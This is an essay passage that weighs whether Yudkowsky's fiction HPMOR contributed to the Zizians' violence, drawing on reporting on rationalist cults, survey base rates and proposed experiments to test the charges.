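The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists and transhumanists from the edges of the rationalist community. In 2022 some of them attacked their landlord in California with a sword, and he shot one of them dead. The parents of another member died of gunshot wounds at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 somebody killed the landlord, who was the main witness against the group. A few days later, a US Border Patrol agent and a Zizian died in a gun battle in Vermont. Max Read counts "at least six murders" in his newsletter post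 *The Zizians and the Rationalist death*, but two of the six dead were Zizians shot during the attack on the landlord and the Vermont gun battle.

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 Asterisk article by Ozy Brennan, a member of the community, gives the fullest account of the causes. It draws on interviews with ten people connected with the Zizians or other troubled groups. Brennan blames isolation, the members' desperate circumstances, and ten-hour conversations about one another's minds, but above all the groups' beliefs. The Zizians had argued for years for an unusual version of decision theory, in which you should always escalate when someone threatens you. Brennan admits to speculating about how the Zizians work, since there are no former members to ask.

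Brennan traces part of the problem to Yudkowsky's essays, the Sequences, rather than to his fiction. The essays seem to promise an art of thinking that will solve readers' problems and make them part of the small elite that shapes humanity's future. Brennan says flatly that this isn't true. One of the other groups, a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus, built its beliefs on the fiction of a commercial role-playing game, *Mage: The Ascension*.

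The Zizians were active before Yudkowsky began *Project Lawful* in 2021; police had arrested four of them at a protest against CFAR in 2019. This weakens the case that the serial influenced them more than HPMOR did, although their belief about threats sounds like an extreme form of its rule. The serial and the group both drew on decision theory that LessWrong users had discussed for years. The clearest sign that reading influenced the Zizians concerns Ziz's own nonfiction blog rather than anything by Yudkowsky. According to the writer Ian Leslie, the man accused of killing the landlord had read the blog but had never met her.

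Even if every Zizian had read HPMOR, that would be little evidence that the story played a causal role. In LessWrong's 2012 survey, 849 of the 1,195 respondents, or 71%, had read at least some of it, so most people in a group drawn from the site would probably have read it, whatever they did later. If reading the story were necessary for joining the Zizians, the chance that a given member had read it would be 100% rather than about 71%. Learning that one member had read it would therefore raise the odds of this theory by a factor of only about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.71).

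A more careful version of the charge starts with Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups. She told Brennan that rationalists see society getting important things wrong and decide to work everything out for themselves, which some of them can't do well. Others give up on the usual authorities and look for somebody even more right to follow. HPMOR could encourage this, since its hero distrusts institutions and can't turn to the adults around him. But it also shows the danger of following someone who seems more right than everyone else, since in the story that person is Voldemort.

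A sense of mission helped some people. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the community's first group house. He told Brennan that he used to get up in the morning because he believed the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He learned, and he got better. Brennan found that groups with practical work to do were usually fine, while those that mostly discussed their own members' psychology went wrong. That suggests people were affected more by the group they were in than by what they had read.

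### Telling a charge from a dislike

Watkins writes that Yudkowsky is not a serious person, that the worst people in the world admire him, and that Grimes, a musician who endorsed the book, has made only one good album. He also says he can't tell whether AI will kill everyone. A reviewer for Arc shares his distaste for the authors' hope of re-engineering humanity, and thinks they play it down to attract allies. But the reviewer thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss them, and so examines their argument in a way that a reader who likes Yudkowsky could learn from.

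Dislike can affect decisions even when it proves nothing. Scott Alexander refused to pay for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* for students in Bangalore, although someone had calculated that this would be a very cheap way to expand the movement. His reasons, reproduced under the story's title in an index of his blog, were that an earlier project of the same kind had made people angry and that "I hate when people get angry at me".

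A real charge against the fiction, unlike a dislike of it, implies a prediction that could turn out false. Researchers could test whether HPMOR manipulates its readers by giving it to a random half of a group of volunteers, and later showing everyone a bad argument that AI is dangerous and a good argument that it isn't.

| If HPMOR mainly teaches | Bad argument that AI is dangerous | Good argument that it isn't |
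|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Readers reject it more often than non-readers | Readers accept it more often |
| Yudkowsky's conclusion | Readers accept it more often than non-readers | Readers reject it more often |

Readers' own impressions can't replace this test, because someone who had only absorbed the author's opinions might also feel that their thinking had improved. The writer Derek Sivers, in his notes on *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, gave the book six out of ten and thought it badly needed an editor, but still "felt it improving my thought processes".

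The same volunteers could help test the charge of self-mythology. Researchers could describe a dilemma in which the sensible thing is to ask for help, and see whether those who had read HPMOR were more likely to act alone. To test the ideology charge, someone could take the names off Harry's speeches against death, mix them with appeals from medical charities, and show them all to critics. If a critic objects to the speeches only after learning who wrote them, the objection is to the author rather than the idea.

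The charge of harm is the hardest to test, because violence is so rare. The 21,000 sets printed in Russia are too few to make much of a natural experiment, though most of their readers have never lived in a group house in California. If a dozen of 300,000 readers joined a violent group, the rate would be one in 25,000. Even if the story were the only cause, one would expect fewer than one such person among 21,000 Russian readers, so an absence of trouble there proves very little.

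A more useful question is whether the story contains the idea people acted on. The Zizians' idea was to escalate whenever someone threatened them. In chapter 19 of HPMOR, Quirrell has older students hold Harry down until he begs them to stop, because Harry has never learned to lose and will otherwise keep escalating until somebody dies. Harry needed the lesson, although the method is cruel and Quirrell is Voldemort.
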